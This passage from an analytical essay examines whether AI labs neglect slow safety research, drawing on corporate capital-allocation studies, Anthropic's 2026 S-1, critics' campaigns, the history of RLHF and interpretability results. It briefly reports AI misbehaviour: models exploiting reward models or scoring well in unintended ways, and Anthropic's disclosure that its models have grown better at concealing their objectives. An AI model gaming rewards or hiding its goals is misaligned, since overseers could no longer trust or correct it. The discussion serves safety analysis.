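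The efficient split doesn't give the more productive division everything if each extra dollar earns less than the one before. If returns rise with the square root of spending and one division is twice as productive as the other, it should get 80% of the budget and the other 20%. By this standard, an AI lab that cut all funding for a less productive line of research would be concentrating its resources too much.

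Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* supports part of the theory. It found that investment by conglomerates' divisions hardly responded to the opportunities in their industries, and that the problem was worse where top managers owned little stock. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 conglomerates studied were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one core business, and their investment had become more like that of independent companies in the same industries.

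Managers may also favour even budgets because an equal split feels sensible. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found from company records that budgets leaned towards equal shares for each business unit. They then asked experienced managers to divide money among the divisions of an imaginary company, where they had no jobs to protect or colleagues to please. The managers' choices still varied with how the company was divided into units. Someone who splits a budget equally among four units gives each 25%, but if the company divides one of them in two, that pair gets two of five equal shares, or 40%. Making safety research its own unit might therefore increase its budget even if nobody at the lab valued it more.

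Subsidies of this kind don't seem to rescue weak businesses. Bardolet, Lovallo and Rumelt (2010), in *The hand of corporate management in capital allocations*, found no evidence that subsidised businesses were more likely to become profitable. Lovallo, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Resource re-allocation capabilities in internal capital markets*, studied several thousand companies over 18 years and found that those that moved more money between units from year to year were generally more profitable, except at the most extreme levels. They caution that they can't show which caused which. Profitable companies may find it easier to move money.

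In the survey of European finance chiefs, 84% said they picked winners at least sometimes, while 47% said they at least sometimes divided money more evenly than financial criteria suggested, though only 12% did so often or always. Companies that frequently picked winners were more likely to even out their budgets than those that rarely picked winners (52% against 22%). Among companies that evened out their budgets, the most common reason was that people see a division's budget as a sign of its future role, which 37% rated very or highly important. A lab's leaders might hesitate to cut a safety team for the same reason, since its members and recruits would see the cut as a sign of the company's plans.

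This evidence has weaknesses. Only 11.6% of the companies that received the European survey answered it, and the other survey found that corporate socialism matters less in the United States, where OpenAI is based, than abroad. *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2013) reviews later work that casts doubt on the older studies of conglomerates. Those studies treated a conglomerate's division and an independent company in the same industry as comparable, but the two may differ in size, age and productivity. When researchers allowed for such differences, much of the apparent waste disappeared. This criticism doesn't affect Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo's experiments, which involved no such comparison.

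It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to slow safety research. A safety team may look weak by financial measures, so a habit of splitting budgets evenly should help it. But these studies mostly concern whole business units, and slow safety research is often a small part of a larger one. OpenAI combines alignment with post-training, so an even split among its three research areas would give the combined area a third of the compute without protecting any slow project inside it. The studies also measure budgets by what companies earn, so in the two-project example, a company that gave B some money would look inefficient even though the world would be better off.

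### OpenAI's defence of its priorities

OpenAI's leaders say they both concentrate resources and protect exploration. Chen told Core Memory in December 2025 that refusing projects was part of good leadership, because researchers need to know which work comes first. As a recent example of concentrating resources, he said he and Pachocki had focused on pre-training for the previous six months and built a strong team around it. He said OpenAI's models could now compete with Google's Gemini 3 in that area. Even a person who told The Irish Times that original research had become hard to do at OpenAI said the company was getting "really big gains" from its work on language models.

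In the same interview Chen said that OpenAI uses more compute to explore new methods than to train its finished models. He warned against chasing small leads over competitors, because he said the company that finds the next major method gains far more. He cited the reasoning models as an unpopular bet that OpenAI had funded. He also called concentrating on profit a trap, arguing that a company that does the best research will easily make money. In February 2026 he told the newspaper that long-term research took "the majority of our compute and investment", and that this included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

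These statements conflict with the idea that nearly all of OpenAI's research effort goes to the next product, but they are quite open to interpretation. Suppose a lab uses 50 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers, 15 to train finished models and 35 for experiments. Chen's December statement would be true of this lab, because it uses more compute for exploration than for final training. His February statement would be true only if "our compute" meant research compute, of which experiments take 70%.

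Outsiders also can't tell how much of this exploration is slow-payoff research and how much serves the next language model. The number of projects doesn't show their size either. A lab could spend 90% of its research compute on a dozen main bets and still run hundreds of small projects on the rest. Chen could settle much of this by publishing the compute shares and the definitions behind them.

### Fast feedback from current models

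In his February statement, Chen also argued that combining research with real-world use gives researchers faster feedback and makes their work more rigorous. He was speaking of research in general, but the argument applies to safety too. Researchers who reason about future systems may follow a bad idea for years, but testing methods on current models can reveal a mistake within weeks. Millions of users will also produce failures that no researcher thought to test for. On this view, moving compute to the most successful models also helps safety researchers because it gives them better systems to study.

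Feedback could also increase support for slow research. In the two-project example, the lab started funding B once its leaders could see whether it was good, but in practice they would have only an imperfect test. Suppose a trial on current models is right about B with probability q, whether B is good or bad. After a pass, the lab expects to gain 0.4 × 10 × q, or 4q, from funding B. This is more than the 3 it would get from a disappointing A only if q is above 75%. When A is disappointing, funding B would be better for the world even without a test, since B's average value of 5 is more than 3.

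Test results can be much less reliable for slow safety work than for fast work. A count of successful prompt injections applies directly to the product customers use, whereas a scalable-oversight method might pass its test only because current models aren't capable enough to defeat it. If leaders treat both results as equally informative, they will favour the fast work.

Researchers can partly imitate the future problem of supervising models more capable than people by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. These trials quickly give evidence about which methods fail, and a method that fails one probably doesn't deserve much more compute. A pass is harder to interpret because the lab can't yet measure whether the trials correctly predict how methods will perform on future systems more than 75% of the time.

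## The case that wins pay for safety research

A popular product brings in customers and investors, and their money buys chips and staff that a lab can also use for safety research. The arguments so far have mostly left out this growth and treated a lab's resources as fixed. Some people also claim that safety research has had visible successes of its own, which raised its standing inside labs. The two claims rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

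### What growth can buy

Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, is the best test of the first claim, because its founders set out to do both things at once. One of them, quoted by Contrary Research, said the group left OpenAI believing that more compute would keep improving models and that models also needed something more, "which is alignment or safety". In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the disclosure document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023, about $4.6 billion in 2025, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost 1,056% of revenue in 2023, 160% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

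Those percentages imply that Anthropic spent about $430 million on compute in 2023 and $7.3 billion in 2025, or 17 times as much. If safety research had received 10% of the first sum and 5% of the second, its share would have halved, but its budget would have grown from $43 million to about $370 million. Safety researchers would have had less money for compute than in 2023 only if their share had fallen below about 0.6%. The 10% and 5% shares are invented, and the totals include compute used to serve customers. Still, growth on this scale could outweigh many small transfers from slow projects to fast ones.

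Investors paid for most of this growth at first, because compute cost more than Anthropic's entire revenue in both 2023 and 2025. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A lack of cash therefore did not limit its safety research in 2026, though a shortage of chips or suitable researchers might have.

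Growth also brings large financial commitments. Huxiu put Anthropic's commitments for computing services and leases at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz put its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If sales fell, Anthropic would have to find savings elsewhere, and research not tied to a product would be easy to cut.

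Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reported. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is a warning rather than a forecast. Still, the risk it describes weakens the argument from growth. Even eight times as much money for safety research may be too little if the models improve faster than the methods for checking them.

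Better models can also do some of the safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab with the best models would also have the best help with research, which might benefit slow projects that could never hire enough people. Anthropic added that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine that research.

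The people in charge decide how much of the gain reaches safety research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The balancing requirement lets directors spend on safety even if that reduces profit somewhat, but it doesn't set an amount.

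### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading lab can improve safety at other companies as well as its own, which he calls the race to the top. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Much of the pressure on rivals comes through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

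Amodei had defended the strategy in October 2026 in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that these forces are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. The November essay adds that they still work, but less powerfully, for a company that is behind.

Amodei's main example of a sacrifice was Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it let a small group of partners use them for cyber defence. Amodei said the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lab that was already behind would have found the same delay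 harder to accept, so the case supports the idea that a lead can give a lab time for safety work. But the time went mainly into safety operations for a finished model, so we can learn little from the case about slow research.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts part of Amodei's argument, granting that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 thinks the real plan is to race to the most capable AI that Anthropic believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 objects that the lead will probably be less than a month. Anthropic could not complete a multi-year research programme in that time, even with a very large budget.

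The recruitment mechanism also favours practices that outsiders can see. A candidate can tell a rival that Anthropic publishes long safety reports or withheld a model, but is less likely to know that it kept funding an obscure oversight project through three years of disappointing results. Rivals could match everything candidates mention and still neglect slow research.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose the industry would have ten years for safety research before it builds systems that people can't check, and Anthropic's lead shortens this to eight. If the race to the top raised every lab's yearly safety work by more than 25%, the total would still increase. But a project that needs nine years of experiments, each building on the last, would not finish in time, however much its budget grew. Acceleration therefore harms slow research most, even where safety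 research as a whole gains.

Anthropic's influence on policy is also disputed. Amodei told Calvin that the company played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, replies that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53.

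### The dropped pause commitments and the November statement

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop development, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. That commitment had made its strategy easier to trust. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Calvin included the change in a list of nine criticisms, along with compute deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

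Amodei answered that the policy change gave Anthropic necessary flexibility, that the compute and research spending was ordinary business, and that the company could have handled some of the other matters better. The Mythos delay partly supports him, since Anthropic kept holding the model back for months after dropping the promise. But without that promise, outsiders have lost a public commitment they could check the company's conduct against, and they have to rely more on its leaders' judgement when the company has the most to lose from a delay.

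On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares for the first time, critics launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a campaign led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They also write that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

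According to this last charge, Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win, which reverses the first claim. Amodei would agree with part of it, since he assumes in his own account of the race to the top that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. He and the critics disagree about what Anthropic does with that advantage. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that they included Nobel and Turing prizewinners as well as Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People who disagree this much about AI probably object to different things, and the statement has no figures on safety research, so it is better evidence that the signatories distrust Anthropic than that Anthropic neglects safety research.

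The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the attempt to build self-improving AI as reckless. Anthropic gives a general answer to this kind of charge in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. In his November essay, Amodei also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement across the industry. Mowshowitz, however, concluded from the S-1 that self-improving AI was the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. The proposal and the business plan are compatible if Anthropic wants a limit that binds every lab but won't accept one alone. Its safety policy would then depend heavily on what its competitors do.

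Two other critics doubt the reasoning behind the strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

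### How learning from human feedback became a product

The second claim depends less on trust in one company. Its best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers developed and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, so a person has to write down exactly what counts as success. This is hard for a goal such as being helpful, and the program may find a way to score well that its designers didn't intend.

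In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a solution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their program produced pairs of short video clips of its own behaviour, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

Probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

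If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 88% of the time. The first program then practised getting high scores, people compared new clips, and the process repeated. With about 900 comparisons, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written a reward. On Atari games and other simulated robot tasks, people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

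*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI adapted the method to language in InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several of the new model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

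Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. A leader ranking projects would rarely see a clearer result. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and in November it launched ChatGPT, trained in much the same way.

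ChatGPT was a success for safety researchers, but only partly a visible success for safety research, because the public had no reason to know that its training method came from that field. ChatGPT also owed its success to the underlying language model and to being free and easy to use, so it is uncertain how much the method contributed.

### What the success did for its authors' other work

Leike's career fits the second claim best. He was leading OpenAI's alignment work when ChatGPT appeared, and about seven months later OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's compute. ChatGPT's success probably made OpenAI more willing to listen to its alignment researchers. But the announcement justified the new team on the grounds that the old method relied on human feedback, and people can't give reliable feedback on the work of systems much more capable than themselves.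 Leike resigned within a year, complaining about OpenAI's priorities.

Other authors had left before the method became famous. Amodei and Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic, where feedback training became both part of the product and a subject of safety research. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center to work on more theoretical problems. These careers don't show that a successful project protects its authors' slower work inside the same company, but they are a poor test because most of the team had left before OpenAI could reward them for ChatGPT.

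A common objection is that the safety work that succeeds is the kind that also helps sell products. Feedback training is an example. It rewards answers that people like, which are sometimes wrong, so it can even hide the slower problem of supervising systems that people can't fully check.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano replied to critics of RLHF that it was a basic step towards more ambitious safety techniques, and that it had done little to speed up commercial AI because simpler training on good examples worked nearly as well. The second point is a reasonable defence against the charge of acceleration, but it weakens the case that RLHF's success earned funding for safety research. If OpenAI could have made a similar product without RLHF, the researchers who developed the method had less of a claim on the proceeds.

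Safety researchers also helped build the scaling programme, the effort to improve language models by making them much larger. The journalist Karen Hao describes this in *Empire of AI* (2025). Amodei wanted to move feedback training beyond simulated robots, which required a language model good enough to discuss human values. He worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model, and safety researchers trained larger and larger versions. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

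Amodei argued at the time that OpenAI should build such models quickly but not release them immediately, so that it would have a lead over less careful developers. Defenders add that somebody else would soon have built them. Hao disputes this, pointing out that Google's leaders didn't commit to one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI safety researcher, took the case for scaling to DeepMind in 2019, and in 2026 he signed the statement against Anthropic. Safety research thus gained better models to study, but it also helped start the race that now leaves it less time.

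### Interpretability in public

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has also had public successes and is harder to dismiss as product development. Inside a language model, many concepts overlap in long lists of numbers. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to rewrite these numbers as a combination of separate "features", most of them inactive at any one time. One feature became active when Claude read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for about a day.

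In March 2025 Anthropic showed that Claude could plan ahead. When asked for a rhyming couplet, the model chose "rabbit" as the last word of the second line before it began writing that line. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Most people can understand these results in a minute, which is unusual for safety research.

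There is some evidence that these successes brought support. A month after the rhyming experiment, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track. He said Anthropic was doubling down on it, aiming to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In the same month, Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Amodei's essay is a rare case of a lab leader connecting safety results with a decision to invest more. But "doubling down" doesn't specify how many researchers or chips the work would get, and interpretability already had a powerful supporter at Anthropic, co-founder Chris Olah, who had worked on it for years.

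The demonstrations also made the field look closer to its goal than it was. The 2024 team warned that finding all of a model's features with its method would take far more compute than training the model did. The 2025 team got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the requests it tried, and even short requests took hours of human effort. Finding a model's idea of a bridge is also much easier than finding a plan the model is trying to hide. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

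## The case that competition and delay matter more than wins

A lab might neglect slow research even if it had never had a famous success, though Anthropic's critics and defenders both assume that winning changes what happens to safety research. Rivals press the lab to release better models, and the benefits of slow research come late, with many of them going to competitors and the public. On this view, a famous success only shows where resources would have gone anyway. For example, OpenAI happened to be the company that showed that millions of people wanted chatbots, but it would have moved chips to them as soon as any other company had shown the same.

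Delay and competition can each discourage research without the other. A company may avoid a 15-year project even if it has no rivals, or a one-year project if its many rivals can copy the result. Three large studies of corporate research help separate these causes, although none covers AI.

### Late returns in cancer research

A drug company can't sell a new cancer drug until trials show that it works, usually by showing that patients live longer. The healthier the patients are at the start, the longer this takes. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, the one for patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years, and a company paid for it. The one for patients with early-stage cancer took 18 years, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for it.

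Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tested whether this pattern was general. They divided patients into 201 groups by cancer type and stage, and counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. They used five-year survival as a proxy for how long a trial would have to last. Each 10-percentage-point increase in survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, which had a survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers confined to one place, which had a rate of about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

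Blood cancers help test whether early cancers have fewer trials for reasons other than trial length, such as being scientifically harder to treat or having lower demand. For blood cancers, regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as early evidence that a drug works. Blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials, and at a given survival rate they had about 112% more trials than other cancers. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials there too.

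Patients also benefit when a drug arrives sooner, so a government that cared only about their welfare would somewhat favour short trials. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public with private funding. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded.

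Their model gives two reasons why companies are more impatient than the public. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for it before trials begin, so a long trial uses up the period of protected sales. If the drug takes L years to reach the market, the patent covers this share of its useful life, measured in present value:

Share covered = 1 − δ^(20 − L)

Here δ is the weight society gives to a benefit one year later, allowing for interest and for the chance that something better replaces the drug. If δ is 0.95, the patent covers 58% of the value of a drug with a 3-year trial, but less than 10% of the value of one with an 18-year trial.

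The other reason is that managers may discount the future more heavily than society does. The model multiplies δ by a factor, η, for each year of waiting. Even with a patent that never expired, an η of 0.95 would cut the company's incentive relative to society's by 54% if the wait grew from 3 years to 18. The data can't show whether patents or impatience matters more.

Only the impatience carries over easily to AI, because labs don't depend on 20-year patents for their income. Slow research at a lab may also take three years rather than 18. With an η of 0.95, a three-year wait reduces the incentive by only 14%. A lab would have to be very impatient, with an η of about 0.79, for the same wait to halve the incentive. A lab that expects rivals to catch up within months might well be that impatient, but then competition would be the underlying cause.

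Drug trials also differ from safety research in that a drug company earns nothing from a drug until the trial ends, so it has a strong reason to finish. An AI lab can sell a model years before it completes its research on overseeing later models. Unless a law or a customer requires the results, the lab loses no sales by postponing that research.

The blood cancer result is more encouraging because it suggests that a good early measure can attract money to slow work. The Framingham Heart Study, a government-funded project that followed people for decades, identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Drug companies could then test whether heart drugs lowered either one, without waiting for deaths. Budish and colleagues point out that if a company had paid to find such a measure, most of the benefit would have gone to other firms.

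A reliable early test for scalable oversight would have the same problem, since every lab could use it. It would also be harder to establish than the Framingham measures, which researchers could check by waiting to see who fell ill.

The cancer study also has weaknesses. About half of its trials had no recorded sponsor, which makes the comparison of public and private funding less certain. The statistician Chris Barker argues in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* that the trial registry is a non-random subset of all cancer trials, containing only those that the National Cancer Institute sponsors. The numbers may therefore be off, but Barker didn't repeat the main analysis on better data and so hasn't shown that the pattern is false. In Barker's own sample of industry-sponsored trials, only 2.3% listed prevention as their main purpose.

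The model also leaves out races between companies. The study is good evidence that delay can discourage research, but it doesn't test the claim about rivals.

### The fall in company science

Competition may help explain a longer-term shift in American business away from publishing science and toward patenting. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) matched 452,297 scientific articles to 4,608 publicly traded US companies that did research and held patents. Between 1980 and 2006, the average number of articles from companies that published at all fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

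Much of the fall came from new companies that published little, but established ones cut back as well. Those that had published in the early 1980s went from about 19 articles a year to about 14 a decade later. The number of articles in the most influential quarter of journals fell by roughly a third per decade, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

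Arora and colleagues used stock prices to narrow down the reasons. If research had simply become more expensive, investors should have valued companies' existing scientific knowledge more, just as existing houses gain value when building costs rise. Instead, investors came to value a company's publications less, while the value they placed on its patents held steady. Patents also continued to draw on science as much as before, and that science was just as recent. Science was still useful for invention, but companies apparently gained less by doing it themselves.

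The study discusses several possible causes without testing them. Buying inventions from universities and start-ups had become easier. Companies had narrowed their range of businesses, so an unexpected discovery was less likely to fit one of them. Competition had increased, and investors may have become less patient. Some companies may have kept more of their results secret. At IBM, a reward system introduced in 1989 required scientists to earn 25–50% of their "points" through patents, which could have shifted their effort as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

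*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier draft based on 1,014 companies, offers some direct evidence on competition. It found that greater competition from Chinese imports went with more patenting but less science, and suggested that competition turns managers towards short-term results. However, the same companies also cut total R&D and spending on buildings and equipment, so they may just have been short of money. Competition from cheap imports also differs from a race to build the best model, in which the labs have spent more on research every year.

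A later study supports the explanation that companies came to rely on outsiders. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes reduce companies' demand for their own research. AI labs could similarly leave slow safety research to universities and non-profits. But those researchers have far less compute and usually can't study models before release, so they could only partly replace the labs' own work.

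The idea that wins crowd out slow research doesn't easily explain such a broad decline. Thousands of companies in many industries moved away from science over 26 years, and most of them can't have had a win like AlphaGo. Still, the study didn't record visible wins, and a gradual success trap in each company could produce the same trend. Its measure also suits AI labs poorly, because a lab that kept its safety findings secret would appear to have cut its safety research, while one that published many small studies of current models would appear to be doing well.

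### When rivals use the results

A company can patent an invention, but once it publishes a scientific finding, competitors can build on it. For example, after IBM researchers in Zurich announced a new class of superconductors in 1987, several other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks.

*Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) measured how companies respond to this risk. It followed 3,807 US manufacturers from 1980 to 2015, using about 800,000 articles and 1.3 million patents. A patent citing one of the company's own articles counted as internal use of the research, and a citation in another company's patent counted as use by a rival. Use by a rival got more weight if the two companies sold in the same markets.

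In their model, a company adds research up to the point where:

Savings on its own inventions = cost of the research + profit lost because rivals can invent more cheaply

The data fit the model. Companies published more when their own patents had used their science and less when rivals' patents had. In the simplest estimate, a 10% rise in rivals' use of a company's science was associated with about 0.7% fewer articles. This probably understates the effect, because when a field becomes promising, a company and its rivals all do more work in it. To correct for this, Arora and colleagues used differences in state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some rivals for reasons unrelated to the science. The estimated fall then doubled to 1.4%, though they don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

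Over the whole period, rivals' use of company science rose by about 350%, and companies' use of their own rose by about 150%. Arora and colleagues calculate that these changes could account for up to 40% of the fall in publications. That figure is probably too high, because they multiply the estimated effect by 350%, while in their equation the effect compounds, so each further rise reduces an already smaller total. With compounding, rivals' use would reduce the number of articles by about 20% and companies' own use would increase it by about 8%, for a net fall of about 13%. Publications fell by about 60% relative to sales, so the two changes would explain less than a quarter of the decline.

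Part of the study favours the crowding-out view. Publishing increased when a company's valuable patents cited its recent articles, and Arora and colleagues conclude that managers have to show that research is useful inside the company. A project with a visible success would then gain support whether or not the company had rivals. Slow safety research would often be unable to show such usefulness, because it may be useful mainly for models the company hasn't built yet.

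The analogy with patents is weakest on what happens when a rival uses the research. A company that discovers a chemical process loses sales if a competitor copies it. A lab that develops a safety method may lose a selling point when a competitor copies it, but the copying also reduces the chance that an accident elsewhere will bring public anger or strict regulation on the whole industry. Amodei's race to the top depends on rivals copying Anthropic. So the finding that companies do less research when rivals use it may not apply to safety research that prevents disasters.

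Competition alone can stop labs from funding safety research, even if no lab has had a visible success. Suppose that five labs share the market equally, and a safety project that costs 10 would prevent expected harm worth 100. The public would suffer 85 of that harm, and each lab would suffer 3 through lost customers and new restrictions. No lab would spend 10 to save 3, even though the project is worth ten times its cost. A single lab with the whole market would bear all 15 of the industry's losses, so it would fund the project.

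Competition isn't always the obstacle, though. If the project cost 20, even the lab with no rivals would turn it down, because most of the benefit would still go to the public. Removing competition wouldn't help slow safety research in that case. Someone would have to pay the lab for the work or make it bear more of the harm.

### The pressure on AI labs in 2026

Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Mills (2026) wrote in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Anthropic and OpenAI had to keep offering slightly better models to justify the valuations they hoped for. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and labs would have to outpace competitors to make a profit on that spending. They also had to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper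 to run.

A public listing may add pressure every quarter, when a company has to report its results. A team with nothing to show for three years would go through 12 reports, and investors may not wait that long. By 2010, the average holding period for shares on US exchanges was four months, according to figures that Arora and colleagues cite in their 2018 study. Rapid trading lowers that average, so some investors are far more patient. The Anthropic founders' voting majority also gives them some protection from impatient investors.

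Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models, and that people inside them continually discuss whether to stop. If so, a lab's staff may worry a great deal about safety without changing how the lab divides its chips. A lab that stopped alone would probably lose customers to the others, so this view supports rules that bind every lab.

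Some more optimistic people, including President Trump, point to companies' legal liability for unsafe products. In the example with five labs, a lab would fund the project costing 10 if courts raised its own expected losses from 3 to more than 10. But liability works best when a victim can trace the harm to one company, and victims can't recover much from a company that a catastrophe has bankrupted. Liability would probably help safety operations and quick fixes more than research on systems that nobody has built.

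Mills's reporting relies on industry insiders and critics, and has no figures for safety research. It is good evidence that labs face strong pressure to improve their models, but it doesn't show whether slow safety research lost any compute as a result.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about when a lab cuts its slow research and where the compute goes.

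| Situation | If wins crowd out slow research | If competition is the main cause | If delay is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab has a win but no close rival | Slow research loses resources | Little change | Little change, because it had little to begin with |
| A rival gains ground and the lab has no win | Little change | Slow research loses resources | Little change |
| Timing of cuts | Soon after the lab's own wins | After rivals' releases or under pressure from investors | No link with either |
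| Where the compute goes | To the line of work that won | To whatever will match the rival | To any project that pays off sooner |

The most informative case would be a lab that had a win but no competition. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, comes close, since it had famous successes long before its parent company lost that monopoly. We would also need a lab that faced competition without a win, which means one that is falling behind. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 was a response to progress at Google, but OpenAI already had the most famous product in the field, so slow research would be expected to suffer whether wins or competition were the cause.

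The order of events is also less clear than it looks in the table. A lab's leaders may know about a success months before the public does, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4. If they moved chips away from slow research immediately, the cut would appear to come before the win and so seem to have another cause. A lab may also take chips from slow research to finish a product before its launch, in which case the cut helped produce the win. To establish the order, researchers would need to know when leaders saw the results and when they changed the budgets, as well as when the public announcements were made.

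Comparing several labs could help separate the effect of a win from the effect of pressures that all labs share. Suppose one lab has a major win and cuts slow safety research from 20% of its research compute to 14%, while similar labs without a win cut theirs from 20% to 16%. If the winning lab would have made the same cut as the others without its win, shared pressures account for 4 points of its 6-point cut, and its own success accounts for the other 2.

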